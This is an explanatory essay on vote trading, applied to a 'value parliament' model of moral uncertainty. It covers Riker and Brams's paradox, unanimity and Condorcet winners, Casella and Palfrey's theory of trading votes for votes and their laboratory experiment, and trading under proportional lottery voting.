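Miller (1999) describes in *Logrolling* how a similar problem can arise as legislators build a large coalition. Each wants the deal to include a project for their own district. As others add projects, the benefit to each member shrinks and may become negative. By then everyone would be better off if the deal had never begun, but each still wants to keep their own project in it. Miller gives as an example the Smoot–Hawley Tariff, which the US Congress passed in 1930. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider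 argued in 1935 that it had come to protect industries so indiscriminately that it defeated the purpose of favouring a few deserving ones. Riker and Brams wanted their theory to explain such failures.

### Occasional and systematic trading

Riker and Brams thought occasional trading was "probably socially beneficial" and that the danger came from systematic trading, in which everybody trades. They did not conclude that legislatures should ban trading.

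Their own example supports only the warning. Suppose the three delegates allow just one of the three trades and choose the pair at random. Each delegate then has a two in three chance of gaining 2 and a one in three chance of losing 6, an average loss of two thirds of a point. So even one trade leaves the delegates worse off on average, and making all three guarantees that each of them loses 2.

If opponents lost 6 from each proposal instead of 4, one random trade would be a good bet and all three trades would help everyone. So with stakes as symmetrical as these, the number of trades doesn't determine whether trading is good or bad. The case for occasional trading therefore depends on delegates choosing better trades when they trade rarely. Suppose an agenda contains some proposals whose opponents lose 6 and others whose opponents lose 4. Delegates who make only the trades that benefit them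 most will choose the first kind, and all of them may gain. If they make every trade that benefits them at all, they will also make the harmful ones.

Jones provides some support for this. In his model, the trades that benefit the group tend to be those that benefit the traders most, so a group might do better if its members traded only when they stood to gain a lot. Human legislators may do this without intending to, because finding a partner and agreeing on terms takes time. Simulated delegates in a value parliament could examine every possible trade with little effort, and they would probably trade systematically unless the rules limited trading.

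### The replies and the case of unanimity

Tullock replied to Riker and Brams in the *American Political Science Review* in December 1974, in an exchange that also involved the economist Peter Bernholz. The counterexample survived, and Casella and Macé say one of the few undisputed conclusions about vote trading is that pairwise trades can leave everyone worse off even when they are rational for each trader.

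In an earlier passage that Riker and Brams cite, Buchanan and Tullock said that a voter should keep making bargains until the cost of supporting one more unwanted measure equals the expected benefit of the votes received in return. This rule counts only the trader's own costs and benefits, so when Heritage and Thrift follow it and give up 3 to avoid losing 4, they ignore Nature's loss. Buchanan and Tullock knew about such losses, since their farmers' road bargains produced them, so the disagreement was largely about how common and serious they were.

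Riker and Brams report that Coleman, the other early defender of vote trading, calculated in 1969 that it is profitable only if political exchange is completely free and frictionless. That condition excludes arbitrary decision rules, and a parliament with a fixed majority rule seems unlikely to meet it.

One possible remedy is to require unanimity, since a delegate with a veto can block any deal that would harm it. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in an article also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, extended the analysis to this rule and found the reverse paradox. Trades that would together make everyone better off don't take place, because each one would harm the traders and benefit the non-trader.

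Each of the six proposals has one opponent, so under unanimity all six fail and everyone gets 0. If all six passed, everyone would get 2. Suppose Heritage and Thrift start by trading votes so that X and Y pass. Heritage gains 2 on X and loses 4 on Y, while Thrift loses 4 on X and gains 2 on Y. Each ends up 2 worse off, and Nature gains 6 without giving up anything. They could pass V and W instead, which they support more strongly, but each would still lose 1. The other pairs have no reason to trade either.

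A delegate who alone refuses to give up its vetoes does very well under this rule. Suppose Heritage and Thrift give up all their vetoes and Nature keeps its own. Then X, Y, W and V pass, while Z and T fail. Nature gets 10, its best possible result, and the other two get −3 each. Under majority rule, the delegate who refused alone got −8.

Riker and Brams had described their result as strictly a prisoner's dilemma, but Uslaner and Davis noted that the dilemma applies differently under unanimity and majority rule. In the classical version, both players would benefit from cooperating, but each does better by defecting. Under unanimity, trading is the cooperative choice and refusing to trade is the defection, so the classical description fits. Under majority rule, trading is the defection, so Uslaner and Davis accepted Riker and Brams's example as a prisoner's dilemma but not a classical one.

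In a value parliament, a package of all six proposals is safer under unanimity than under majority rule, because Heritage and Thrift can't pass a smaller package at Nature's expense. But Nature can still demand the removal of Z or T before it agrees, and the others can make similar demands. Uslaner and Davis also expected the difficulty of reaching agreement to be a more serious problem under unanimity, and to depend on the size of the voting body. A parliament with many value systems might therefore find few packages that nobody vetoes.

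Uslaner and Davis concluded that the paradox is inescapable except under very restrictive conditions. They were more hopeful about real legislatures where trading could benefit everyone, because they expected members to learn to cooperate. They cite experiments in which people who played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly came to cooperate nearly 70% of the time. They also cite a survey of the US House of Representatives in which 15 of 22 new members (68%) and 17 of 21 longer-serving members (81%) said they would trade votes. The survey is weak evidence of learning, because the groups are small and a willingness to trade could lead members into Riker and Brams's paradox as easily as out of the paradox that arises under unanimity. Delegates who meet only once to settle a single agenda would have no chance to learn.

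### How often does this happen?

There seems to be no published estimate of how often trading leaves everyone worse off when stakes are random. Jones comes closest, but he estimates how often a single trade raises the group's total welfare, and a trade can lower that total while still leaving some people better off.

Jones's main examples have eleven voters and two issues. Each voter has a stake between −1 and 1 on each issue. When all stakes are equally likely, exactly one trade in nine benefits the group on average. A random trade lowers the total by 0.082 on average.

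The share of trades that help the group depends heavily on how stakes are distributed among voters. If most voters care little about either issue, about 24.5% of trades help the group. If most care a great deal, no trades do, because each overturned decision disappoints a majority with strong feelings. In the most favourable of Jones's examples, about half the voters strongly oppose each proposal and the rest barely support it. About 95% of trades then help the group, because they mostly give extra votes to the people who care most.

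Jones also examined hypothetical trades in a hypothetical committee, using real Americans' preferences on ten political issues, including gun control, vaccine requirements and healthcare spending, from a national election survey. Across the 45 possible pairs of issues, about a third of trades would help the group, and the expected effect of a random trade was −0.08.

The formula for the six-proposal example lets us roughly calculate how often the paradox occurs in one very special case. Suppose that all six proposals follow the same symmetrical pattern as before, and that the stakes of a proposal's opponent and its two supporters are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One time in three, the opponent cares least and these trades don't happen. One time in six, the opponent cares more than both supporters combined, and the three trades help everyone. The paradox occurs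 in the remaining half of cases. So when the delegates make these trades, they all end up worse off three times out of four.

That figure is almost certainly too high for a real parliament, because the symmetry guarantees that all the delegates gain or lose together. With less regular stakes, one delegate may come out ahead by trading more often than the others or by caring little about what they trade away. For everyone to lose, each delegate must lose more from the others' trades than they gain from their own. Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook observed such outcomes among real people in laboratory experiments they reported in 1980.

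The need for pivotal votes also limits how often harmful trades occur. In Jones's model, a trade has only about a 6% chance of being pivotal with eleven voters and evenly divided issues. That chance approaches zero as the number of voters grows, and falls quickly when opinion is lopsided. A parliament with a hundred independent delegates would rarely split so evenly that one vote mattered. But if the delegates for each value system vote and trade as a bloc, the parliament may behave more like the one with three members. With blocs of 40, 35 and 25 seats, any two can outvote the third, and a bloc that trades away all its votes on a contested issue can change the result.

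## Does trading come to rest, and is the result efficient?

In the six-proposal example, trading stopped after three trades and left every delegate worse off. Gordon Tullock had expected trading to end much better. In an appendix to *The Calculus of Consent*, he made two claims that Casella and Macé consider precise enough to analyse formally. The first is that vote trading will reach the Condorcet winner, an outcome that a majority prefers to each alternative, if one exists. If none exists, majorities can keep reversing their decisions, and his second claim is that trading would stop this.

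An outcome here is a full set of decisions, so two proposals have four possible outcomes. The town's original vote on the reserve and the chapel repair has no Condorcet winner, meaning that whatever outcome the delegates choose, two of the three would prefer another. Nature and Heritage prefer passing both proposals to passing neither. Nature and Thrift prefer passing only the reserve to passing both, because neither wants the chapel repair. Heritage and Thrift prefer passing neither to passing only the reserve. These preferences form a majority cycle.

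### The only possible Condorcet winner

R. E. Park's 1967 argument undercuts Tullock's first claim. Joseph Kadane derived the result independently in 1972 and stated it more precisely.

If preferences are separable, an outcome that goes against the wishes of most delegates on at least one issue can't be the Condorcet winner. Reversing the decision on that issue alone would produce an outcome that every delegate in the majority on that issue prefers. The only possible Condorcet winner is therefore the outcome in which the majority gets its way on every issue, and the delegates would get that outcome by voting without any trades.

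So trading is never needed to reach a Condorcet winner. At best, trades leave it in place or cancel out and restore it.

The argument doesn't show that combining the majority's choice on each issue always produces a Condorcet winner. In the town, that combination passes neither proposal, but Nature and Heritage would rather pass both. The argument also depends on separability. If delegates' views on the chapel depend on what happens to the reserve, there may be no fixed majority on the chapel whose wishes could be restored.

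A Condorcet winner is also not always the best outcome, because it doesn't reflect how much delegates care. Buchanan and Tullock wanted trading to correct this defect. If a Condorcet winner exists, a passionate minority can gain from trading only by moving the parliament away from it. Tullock's first claim therefore fits poorly with his and Buchanan's earlier case for trading.

### Are vote trading and majority cycles the same thing?

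Peter Bernholz argued in 1973 that wherever delegates can profit from trading votes, there is a majority cycle. Koehler's *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975) offered a proof that profitable vote trades and majority cycles require exactly the same preferences. If that were right, delegates would trade only where a cycle already existed, so trading could hardly cure majority cycles. By contrast, Casella and Macé report that John Ferejohn argued there is no logical connection between whether a Condorcet winner exists and whether trading comes to rest.

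Bernholz's claim is easy to confirm with three delegates. Any two delegates who would gain from a trade form a majority, and they prefer its result to the result of voting without trades. So the no-trade result is not a Condorcet winner, and by Park's argument no other result can be one.

With five delegates, two traders are no longer a majority. Suppose the delegates have these stakes on two issues, A and B:

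| Delegate | If A passes | If B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +49 | +12 |
| 2 | −29 | −12 |
| 3 | −29 | −49 |
| 4 | +12 | +29 |
| 5 | −12 | +49 |

Delegates can profit from a trade even when there is no majority cycle. Without trading, A fails and B passes, each by three votes to two, and this outcome is the Condorcet winner. If delegate 1 gives up its vote on B for delegate 3's vote on A, A passes and B fails. Both delegates profit, since delegate 1 gets 49 instead of 12 and delegate 3 loses 29 instead of 49.

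The dispute also depended on whether a trade is a promise or a permanent transfer. Koehler meant his argument to cover both, and one trade in his example helps a member break an earlier agreement. If the town's delegates can break agreements, their majority cycle can keep them bargaining forever. Nature and Heritage agree to pass both proposals. Nature then joins Thrift to defeat the chapel repair, and Heritage then joins Thrift to defeat the reserve. This gives Nature and Heritage a reason to make their original deal again. Koehler wanted to show that the instability follows logically from the preferences, though he didn't expect real legislatures to behave so frantically.

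If trades permanently transfer votes, the town's bargaining ends after one trade, even though the majority cycle remains. Heritage then holds two of the three votes on the chapel repair, and Nature holds two of the three on the reserve. Nature and Thrift still prefer the reserve alone, but they no longer have the votes to defeat the chapel repair.

Such confusion about terms was common. In *Sour Notes on the Theory of Vote Trading*, Ferejohn (1974) complained that writers on the subject had produced many careful examples but few general theorems, and agreed on remarkably few definitions. According to Casella and Macé, the frustration he expressed effectively ended theoretical work on trading votes for votes until very recently.

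### Why trading in pairs comes to an end

Casella and Palfrey (2019) supplied the missing definitions in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*. In their model, a vote is like a paper ballot marked with the name of an issue. Whoever receives it can cast it or trade it again, and the original owner can't take it back. Preferences are separable. Delegates may start with different numbers of votes, so the model can also describe a value parliament with large and small delegations.

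Trading proceeds in steps. At each step, a group of delegates can exchange votes if doing so would make every member better off if voting took place immediately. If there is one such group, its members trade. If there are several, a selection rule picks one, perhaps at random, and its members trade. This repeats from the new distribution of votes. When there is no such group, the distribution is a stable allocation and the delegates vote.

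In the five-delegate example, the trade between delegates 1 and 3 gives delegates 2 and 4 a reason to trade. Delegate 2 gives up its vote on B for delegate 4's vote on A, which reverses both results. Delegate 2 now loses 12 instead of 29, and delegate 4 gains 29 instead of 12. Nobody can profit from another trade, so trading ends. The decisions are the same as before trading began, although different delegates hold the votes.

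Casella and Palfrey show that trading between pairs cannot go on forever, even though each trade can make others profitable. To do this, they give each delegate a score. For every vote a delegate holds, they add the size of its stake on that issue, whether or not it is winning there. Delegate 1 starts with one vote on each issue and a score of 49 + 12 = 61. Swapping its vote on B for a second vote on A raises its score to 49 + 49 = 98.

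Any profitable trade of one pivotal vote for another raises both traders' scores, because each gives up an issue it was winning in order to win one that matters more to it. Trades between other delegates don't affect a delegate's score. A delegate can't score more than it would by holding every vote, which is 5 × 61 = 305 for delegate 1. The votes can be distributed in only finitely many ways, so the scores can't keep rising forever.

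A delegate's score can fall when it has to give up several votes in one trade. Suppose it gives up two votes on an issue where its stake is 4 in return for one vote on an issue where its stake is 5. It may benefit from winning the second issue, but its score falls by 3. The score can fall this way only when the first issue had a margin of more than one vote. If delegates trade no more votes than they need to, the trade reduces that margin to one, and the parliament eventually runs out of issues with wide margins.

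Delegates must also not trade votes that make no difference to the result. Casella and Palfrey describe five delegates, voting on four proposals, who include such votes in their trades. Each of their four trades benefits both traders, but the fourth returns every vote to its original owner, so the sequence can begin again. A parliament that allows only pairwise trades can prevent such loops by refusing to transfer votes that don't help change a result.

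### Trades among larger groups

Riker and Brams thought trading would come to rest only if delegates traded in pairs. Trades among larger groups can indeed cycle endlessly. In another of Casella and Palfrey's examples, four delegates each sponsor a proposal that is worth 2 to its sponsor and −1 to each of the other sponsors. Three more delegates support all four proposals, so each passes by four votes to three, and each sponsor gets 2 − 3 = −1.

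The four sponsors can jointly agree to defeat all four proposals. Sponsors 1 and 2 swap votes so that both their proposals fail, sponsors 3 and 4 do the same, and all four get 0. But sponsors 1 and 2 can then return each other's votes and revive their proposals, which gives them 1 each and the other two −2 each. Sponsors 3 and 4 respond by reviving theirs, and all four are back at −1 with their original votes.

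Casella and Palfrey prove that there is always another sequence of trades that ends, whatever the size of the groups. They number the delegates. When a group wants to trade, several ways of moving votes often produce the same result, and they choose one that raises the score of the group's lowest-numbered member. Delegate 1 has the lowest number in every group it joins, so its score rises whenever it trades, and eventually it must stop. After that, delegate 2 has the lowest number in every group it joins, so it must also stop, and so on through the list. Trades on issues with wide margins can interrupt this pattern, but only a limited number of times.

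If the selection rule gives every profitable trade some chance at each step, trading is certain to end eventually. Suppose that from any distribution of votes, the delegates have at least a probability *p* of reaching a stable allocation within *L* trades. The probability that they are still trading after *m* × *L* trades is at most (1 − *p*)^*m*, which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. Trading could still last a long time if *p* is tiny.

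### Efficient but unfair

If groups of any size can trade, every stable allocation leads to a Pareto optimal outcome. Otherwise, some other outcome would be better for every delegate, and they could all redistribute their votes to reach it, so the allocation would not be stable.

This proof requires that all the delegates can make a deal together. Riker and Brams allowed only pairs to trade, so their three delegates could get stuck at 0 each. If all three could trade together, they would return the votes, but the sequence could then start again.

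Heritage and Thrift can prevent this by trading twice with each other before Nature makes a deal. Nature then gets −8 while Heritage and Thrift get 5 each, as the previous section described. Casella and Macé point out that this allocation is stable even when all three delegates can trade together.

The outcome is also Pareto optimal. Only proposals Z and T pass, and each adds 5 to the combined payoff of Heritage and Thrift. Each of the other four proposals would reduce that payoff, so 10 is the most the two can get between them, and any change would leave at least one of them with less than 5.

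Voting without trades gives (2, 2, 2), which is also Pareto optimal, so we can't use the Pareto standard to choose between the two outcomes. A delegate who didn't know which pair would trade twice would have good reason to prefer that no one trade. If each pair were equally likely, each delegate could expect (5 + 5 − 8) / 3, or two thirds of a point, compared with a certain 2. Trading can therefore lower every delegate's expected score even when its outcome is Pareto optimal.

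### How trading can miss the Condorcet winner

Casella and Palfrey also tested Tullock's first claim against their model. In their counterexample, five delegates vote on three proposals, and all three would pass without trading.

| Delegate | A | B | C | Payoff if all pass | Payoff if only A passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +1 | −3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | −7 | +1 | +4 | −2 | −7 |
| 3 | +1 | −4 | +2 | −1 | 1 |
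| 4 | −1 | +4 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | +4 | −1 | +2 | 5 | 4 |

Passing all three proposals is the Condorcet winner. Delegates 2 and 3 trade votes on A and B, and both proposals fail. Delegates 4 and 5 then trade, and both pass again. Finally, delegates 1 and 3 trade votes on B and C, which leaves only A passing, and trading stops.

Delegates 2, 4 and 5, a majority, would all prefer the original outcome. But they can't restore it, because delegate 3 now holds three of the five votes on B and wants B to fail. If the delegates' payoffs are on a common scale, the total payoff has also fallen from 5 to 1.

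If delegates start with equal votes and there is a Condorcet winner, an outcome that would beat every other in a majority vote, trading always reaches it when there are only three delegates or only two issues. With three delegates, any two are a majority, so no pair would want to trade away from it. With two issues, every profitable trade reverses both results, because a delegate will give up one issue only to win the other. Trading can therefore lead only to the original outcome or its opposite, and the supporters of the more popular one always have enough votes to get it.

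### Why foresight doesn't solve the problem

Casella and Palfrey found that in their model, farsighted delegates can reach worse outcomes than shortsighted ones, even though foresight might have helped Delegate 2 in the last example. Delegate 2 made the first trade and moved from −2 to 4, but later trades left it at −7. It might have refused the first trade if it had foreseen the later ones.

In Casella and Macé's version, farsighted delegates judge a trade by the final outcome of the whole sequence of trades. They may accept a temporary loss if they prefer that outcome to the one in place when they trade. An allocation of votes is farsightedly stable if no such sequence leads away from it.

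Farsighted trading can never end at a Condorcet winner. By Park's argument, only the starting outcome can be a Condorcet winner, and the delegates who make the first trade must prefer the final outcome to the starting one, so the two must differ. The shortsighted delegates in the two-issue example returned to the starting outcome only because delegates 1 and 3 didn't anticipate that others would undo their trade.

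Farsighted delegates may also never reach a stable distribution of votes. In the two-issue example, the original distribution isn't farsightedly stable because delegates 1 and 3 can gain by trading. The second isn't stable either, because delegates 2 and 4 can gain by reversing the results. The third is stable, but farsighted delegates would never reach it, since delegates 1 and 3 would have no reason to start a sequence of trades that ends with the original decisions.

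This result partly reflects a peculiar definition of foresight. It treats the original distribution as unstable because delegates 1 and 3 could trade, even though delegates 2 and 4 would immediately undo the trade's effect. Delegates who anticipated this might see that the trade was pointless and keep their votes. Casella and Macé accept that the conclusions depend on this definition and that theorists should study others.

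### What people did in the laboratory

Casella and Palfrey (2017), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, tested the theory on 85 Columbia University students in committees of five. One task used the two-issue stakes given earlier, and two others had three issues each. Every student could see the whole committee's stakes and the current distribution of votes. They traded by computer, one vote for one vote. When someone accepted an offer, the student who had posted it could see how the trade would affect the result before confirming it. Trading lasted two or three minutes, with ten seconds added after each trade. The students' pay depended partly on how the votes turned out and averaged $36.

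Casella and Palfrey compared the students' trades with 5,000 computer simulations of random trading for each task.

| Task | Final allocations that were stable | Trades that benefited both traders | Random trades that benefited both traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two issues | 76% | 17% | 3% |
| Three issues, first set of stakes | 64% | 26% | 1% |
| Three issues, second set of stakes | 64% | 18% | 1% |

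Just over two thirds of the final allocations were stable, and more than 80% were within one trade of stability. Across the three tasks, the theory predicted that a delegate would gain votes on an issue in 14 cases and lose votes in 15. On average, the students moved in the predicted direction in all 29 cases.

The individual trades fit the theory less well. Only about a fifth immediately benefited both traders, although this was far more than random trading would produce. In every task, more than 40% of trades changed neither trader's payoff. Students often collected votes on the issues they cared about most, even when they were already winning those issues or would still lose them.

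Casella and Palfrey suspect that the students took extra votes to protect themselves against later trades. The students don't seem to have wanted these votes for their own sake. They rejected about a third of the trades that others had accepted, and more than two thirds of the rejected trades would have given them a vote on an issue they valued more. They also tended to stop when no profitable trade remained, even if they could still have collected more votes on their favourite issues.

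The stability figures are weak evidence of how well the students bargained, because trades that change no outcome can also produce stability. If a student adds a spare vote to the winning side, the margin grows, and no single vote on that issue is pivotal any longer. In the two-issue task, one random trade had at least a 30% chance of making an unstable distribution stable. Still, the students' committees ended closer to stability than the simulated ones.

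The spare votes also left many decisions unchanged. Although 96% of groups made at least one trade, the most common final outcome in every task was the one they would have reached without trading. This outcome was also the Condorcet winner, but that only weakly supports Tullock's first claim, because it was the most common outcome even in the task where the theory predicted that trading would lead to a different one. With the stakes that Casella and Palfrey chose, the students' total payoff was also highest when trading didn't change the outcome.

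The students showed little sign of successful foresight. Fewer than one trade in ten left both traders better off at the end of the round than when they made it, and on average a trade was twice as likely to leave them worse off. All three tasks had a Condorcet winner, so the experiment couldn't test Tullock's claim that trading ends majority cycles.

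## Does deciding by weighted lottery make trading safer?

Under majority rule, a delegate that loses every issue has nothing to trade, because its votes can't change a result. Under proportional chances voting, a lottery picks the winner, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In a parliament of a hundred seats, each vote adds one percentage point to an option's chance, whether or not that option has a majority.

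Newberry and Ord give two reasons for preferring this rule. It protects minorities, because a bloc with 51% of the seats no longer controls everything. It also gives large parties a reason to bargain with small ones, since even a few votes for an option the large parties dislike give it a real chance of winning.

Suppose Bostrom's parliament of 90 egoist and 10 utilitarian delegates has to decide how much of the person's income to give away. Each side scores its favourite option at 100 and its least favourite at 0. The egoists want to keep everything and the utilitarians want to give everything away, so without a deal, the lottery gives the egoists an expected score of 90 and the utilitarians 10. A compromise of giving away 15% is worth 15 to the utilitarians, who value it in proportion to the money, and 95 to the egoists, because the money would only have bought minor luxuries. Both sides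 therefore do better if everyone votes for the compromise, which makes it certain to win. Under majority rule, the egoists could get 100 by outvoting the utilitarians, so they would have no reason to accept the deal.

The rule resembles Random Dictator, a procedure in which a lottery chooses one voter to decide. Newberry and Ord reject that name because delegates bargain before the lottery, so the winning vote may well be for a compromise.

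### Nobody runs out of votes to sell

Newberry and Ord don't work through a case in which delegates trade votes across several motions. The figures below are new calculations that apply their rule to the earlier examples.

When Nature, Heritage and Thrift each sponsored a proposal worth +5 to its sponsor and −2 to each of the others, majority rule let Nature and Heritage trade votes and leave Thrift out. Under the lottery, Nature's reserve has only a two-thirds chance of passing after that trade, so Nature still wants Thrift's vote and will trade its own vote on Thrift's rebate for it. Heritage wants Thrift's vote on the chapel for the same reason.

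| Trades made so far | Nature expects | Heritage expects | Thrift expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nature with Heritage | 4/3 | 4/3 | −1 |
| Also Thrift with Nature | 7/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Also Thrift with Heritage | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three proposals are then certain to pass and everyone is better off than without trading, so the lottery works here as Newberry and Ord hoped. Nature and Heritage would each have kept 4/3 points if both had refused to trade with Thrift, but either could have gained another point by breaking such a pact.

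The same feature does harm if each of the other delegates loses 3 instead of 2 when a proposal passes. The delegates still want to make all three trades, since a trader gains 5/3 and loses 1 in each. But the three trades together take each delegate from an expected −1/3 to −1. Because votes never lose their value, delegates can keep trading until no profitable exchange remains, and this helps only if the exchanges together are good for everyone.

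### The six proposals under a lottery

In Riker and Brams's example, trades are not safer under a weighted lottery. Each of the six proposals has two supporters and one opponent, so without trading each has a 2/3 chance of passing. Each delegate's stakes add up to 2, so each delegate's expected payoff is 4/3.

The three original trades still benefit the traders. In each trade, a trader gives up a 1/3 chance of passing a proposal worth 2 to it and gains a 1/3 chance of defeating a proposal worth −4 to it, for a net expected gain of 2/3. The delegate outside the trade has an expected loss of 2. After all three trades, each proposal has a 1/3 chance of passing and each delegate has an expected value of 2/3.

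Under majority rule, trading stopped there because the last supporter's vote for each proposal could not change the result. In the lottery, that vote still gives the proposal a one in three chance of passing. Nature holds the last vote for X and Thrift holds the last vote for Z. Each values its own proposal at 3 and would lose 4 if the other's passed. They swap votes, and each gains 1/3 in expectation. Heritage, which mildly supported both proposals, loses 4/3. Nature and Heritage then make a similar trade on Y and T, and Heritage and Thrift make one on V and W.

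| Trades made so far | Chance that each proposal passes | Each delegate expects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| The original three | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Three more | 0 | 0 |

So the delegates end up exactly where majority rule left them, after twice as many trades. The condition for harm hasn't changed either. If *a* is the opponent's loss on each proposal and *m* and *s* are the gains to its mild and strong supporters, the six trades together change each delegate's expectation by

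(4/3)(*a* − *m* − *s*).

Under majority rule, the three trades changed it by 2(*a* − *m* − *s*). The lottery reduces the loss but can't turn it into a gain.

Deciding by weighted lottery makes the worst case less bad. If Nature refuses to trade while Heritage and Thrift make all the trades they can with each other, Nature expects −2, compared with −8 under majority rule. Nature can also start trading later, because the other two still want its votes.

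All three delegates could agree to vote for everything, which would give each of them a certain 2. But each delegate can gain by breaking this agreement. If Nature alone votes against the two proposals it dislikes, each of those proposals passes with a chance of 2/3 instead of 1, and Nature gains 8/3. If all three delegates do this, each also loses 10/3 from the other two's votes, and they are back at 4/3. Under majority rule, a lone opponent can't defeat a proposal that the others support, so the delegates would get their 2 without any agreement, as long as nobody traded. To get it under the lottery, they need an agreement that binds each delegate's vote as well as each pair's trades.

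### Selling votes for money

A theorem seems to contradict this. Xefteris and Ziros (2017), in *Strategic Vote Trading in Power Sharing Systems*, studied an election between two parties that share power in proportion to their votes. A voter's payoff is their stake multiplied by their party's share. For anyone who cares only about expected payoffs, this is equivalent to a lottery, since 40% of the power is worth as much as a 40% chance of all of it. Before the election, voters can sell their votes or bid money for other people's, and those with weak preferences sell to those with strong ones. As Casella and Macé state the result, no voter expects to be worse off than if trading were forbidden, provided that voters in the same position behave alike.

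The argument that trading is safe depends mainly on the assumptions that voters' preferences are private and that each voter is equally likely to favour either party. If someone stays out of the market while two others trade, the vote is as likely to move towards that person's party as away from it, so on average the trade does them no harm. Every voter can therefore secure the no-trade payoff by keeping their vote, and will trade only if they expect to do better.

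In Xefteris and Ziros's model, the external costs cancel because the two sides of an issue are symmetrical. Riker and Brams's delegates are symmetrical, in that each has the same set of stakes, but the two sides of each proposal are not. Two delegates support each proposal, and every profitable trade moves a vote to its single opponent, so the non-trader is always on the side that loses votes. Hiding from the delegates which of the three roles they will play wouldn't help, because all three roles end badly.

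The safety of vote trading also depends on what votes are traded for. If Ann sells Bob her vote for cash, the sale affects only one decision, and the cash itself harms nobody else. If Bob instead gives Ann his vote on another issue, the trade also affects a second decision that binds everyone. Value delegates have no cash, although a budget of votes to allocate across issues could partly substitute for it.

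The voting rule still matters. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, analysed a market for votes under majority rule, and their model also makes each voter equally likely to favour either alternative. If any trade occurs in their equilibrium, one person ends up with a majority of the votes and decides alone. With enough voters, people do worse on average than they would by voting without trading. Casella and Macé attribute the contrast with Xefteris and Ziros to pivotality, meaning that under majority rule the value of a vote jumps at the halfway mark.

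### When everyone knows who wants what

Another of Casella and Macé's examples shows how much depends on privacy. Ann, Alex and Bob vote on a proposal worth 12 to Ann, 10 to Alex and −30 to Bob. Casella and Macé show that no price would balance supply and demand for votes under majority rule. A price can balance them under a lottery, but the sellers can lose.

Without trading, the proposal has a two-in-three chance of passing, which is worth 8 to Ann, 6⅔ to Alex and −20 to Bob. Each vote is worth 10 to Bob, 4 to Ann and 3⅓ to Alex. If the price is 5, Ann and Alex both sell, and the proposal is certain to fail. Bob loses only the 10 he paid. Ann and Alex get 5 each, which is less than the lottery was worth to either of them without trading. Yet each was right to sell, because keeping a vote while the other sold would have been worse.

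The total across all three has risen from −5⅓ to 0, so someone who adds up stakes would approve, but Ann and Alex would not. Alex was a known ally of Ann's, so Alex's sale was bound to hurt her.

*Vote Trading under Complete Information* (Xefteris and Ziros, 2017), a draft of a paper they published in 2018, assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Under plurality rule, where the party with more votes takes all the power, nobody trades in equilibrium. A buyer on the losing side would rather sell, and once only one side is buying, its buyers keep cutting their bids. Under power sharing, there is always an equilibrium in which everybody trades. The strongest supporter of each party buys, and everyone else sells to these two.

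The result can be far from what most voters want. Suppose 60 of 100 voters support party L and 40 support party R. L's strongest supporter has a stake of 10, R's strongest supporter has a stake of 30, and everyone else has a stake of about 5. Without trading, L has 60% of the power. When everyone trades, it has 25.5%, by Xefteris and Ziros's formula. An ordinary L supporter loses about 1.7 and receives less than 0.08 for their vote. The total payoff falls by about 28 because L's supporters have larger total stakes than R's. With other numbers the total would rise, and Xefteris and Ziros conclude that trading can move it either way.

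They do see a kind of fairness in the outcome. With many voters, the parties' shares of power are proportional to the stakes of the two buyers, which matches Aristotle's idea of proportional justice. But the stakes of the other 98 voters don't count. If value delegates had some currency to pay with, the buyers would tend to be those who treat the issue as momentous. Fixing each theory's power by its number of seats was supposed to prevent such delegates from gaining extra power.

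Delegates' preferences are also hard to keep private. Xefteris and Ziros studied public preferences because it is unrealistic to assume that members of most legislatures and committees don't know which policies the others prefer. This seems even truer of a value parliament, where everyone can tell how an animal welfare delegate will vote on factory farming. The case of Ann, Alex and Bob therefore probably describes a value parliament better than the reassuring theorem does.

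The laboratory evidence is somewhat more favorable to the lottery. Tsakas, Xefteris and Ziros (2021), in *Vote Trading in Power-Sharing Systems*, had people trade votes for money under each voting rule. Trading raised the total payoff in every version of the power-sharing election they tested, but not under majority rule. However, a substantial share of participants consistently lost from trading even under power sharing, which the theory had not predicted. A theorem about averages allows for bad luck in a few rounds, but not for consistent losses. Some participants may have paid too much for votes or sold them for too little. A delegate that bargains badly would face the same risk, and the people it represents would bear the loss.

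### Delegates who only believe in the lottery

A real lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost nobody wants. If such an option gets 1% of the vote in each of a hundred separate decisions, it has about a 63% chance of winning at least once. Newberry and Ord concede that the rule may look less attractive after a draw like that.

They use Bostrom's trick of letting the delegates believe a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins. This is meant to keep the incentive to compromise without the risk of a bad draw. In a later comment, reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom described this "fake randomization step" as one postulate of a model that was far from complete.

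The device works in the example of the 15% gift, which the egoists accept because they fear a one in ten chance of losing everything. All hundred delegates then vote for the gift, so it wins under either rule. Whenever bargaining leads nearly all delegates to support one option, it doesn't matter that the lottery was a fiction.

A weighted lottery makes trading much safer when bargaining ends in a divided vote. Suppose a delegation with 10 of the 100 seats faces three yes-or-no issues. One is worth 100 to it, but all 90 other seats vote against it there. The other two are worth 20 each, and on both it belongs to a majority of 55 to 45. It trades its ten votes on each smaller issue for 20 votes on the main one, which raises its share there to 30%.

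| Issue | Change in votes for its side | Expected gain if there were a lottery | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main issue | 10 to 30 | +20 | 0 |
| First smaller issue | 55 to 45 | −2 | −20 |
| Second smaller issue | 55 to 45 | −2 | −20 |
| Total | | +16 | −40 |

The delegation still loses the main issue, by 70 votes to 30, and it now also loses two issues it was winning, although it thinks it has made a good bargain. Even if those two issues had been safe without its votes, it would have gained nothing from the trade.

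With only 20 votes to offer, it could never have reached the 51 it needed, and a delegation that knew the real rule would have kept its votes or asked for something else. A delegation that believes in the lottery sees no difference between a thirtieth vote and a fifty-first. It will stop buying wherever the price becomes too high, even if it is just short of a majority. (With several options on the ballot, 30% can win a plurality, but only if the other 70 votes are split among at least three of them.)

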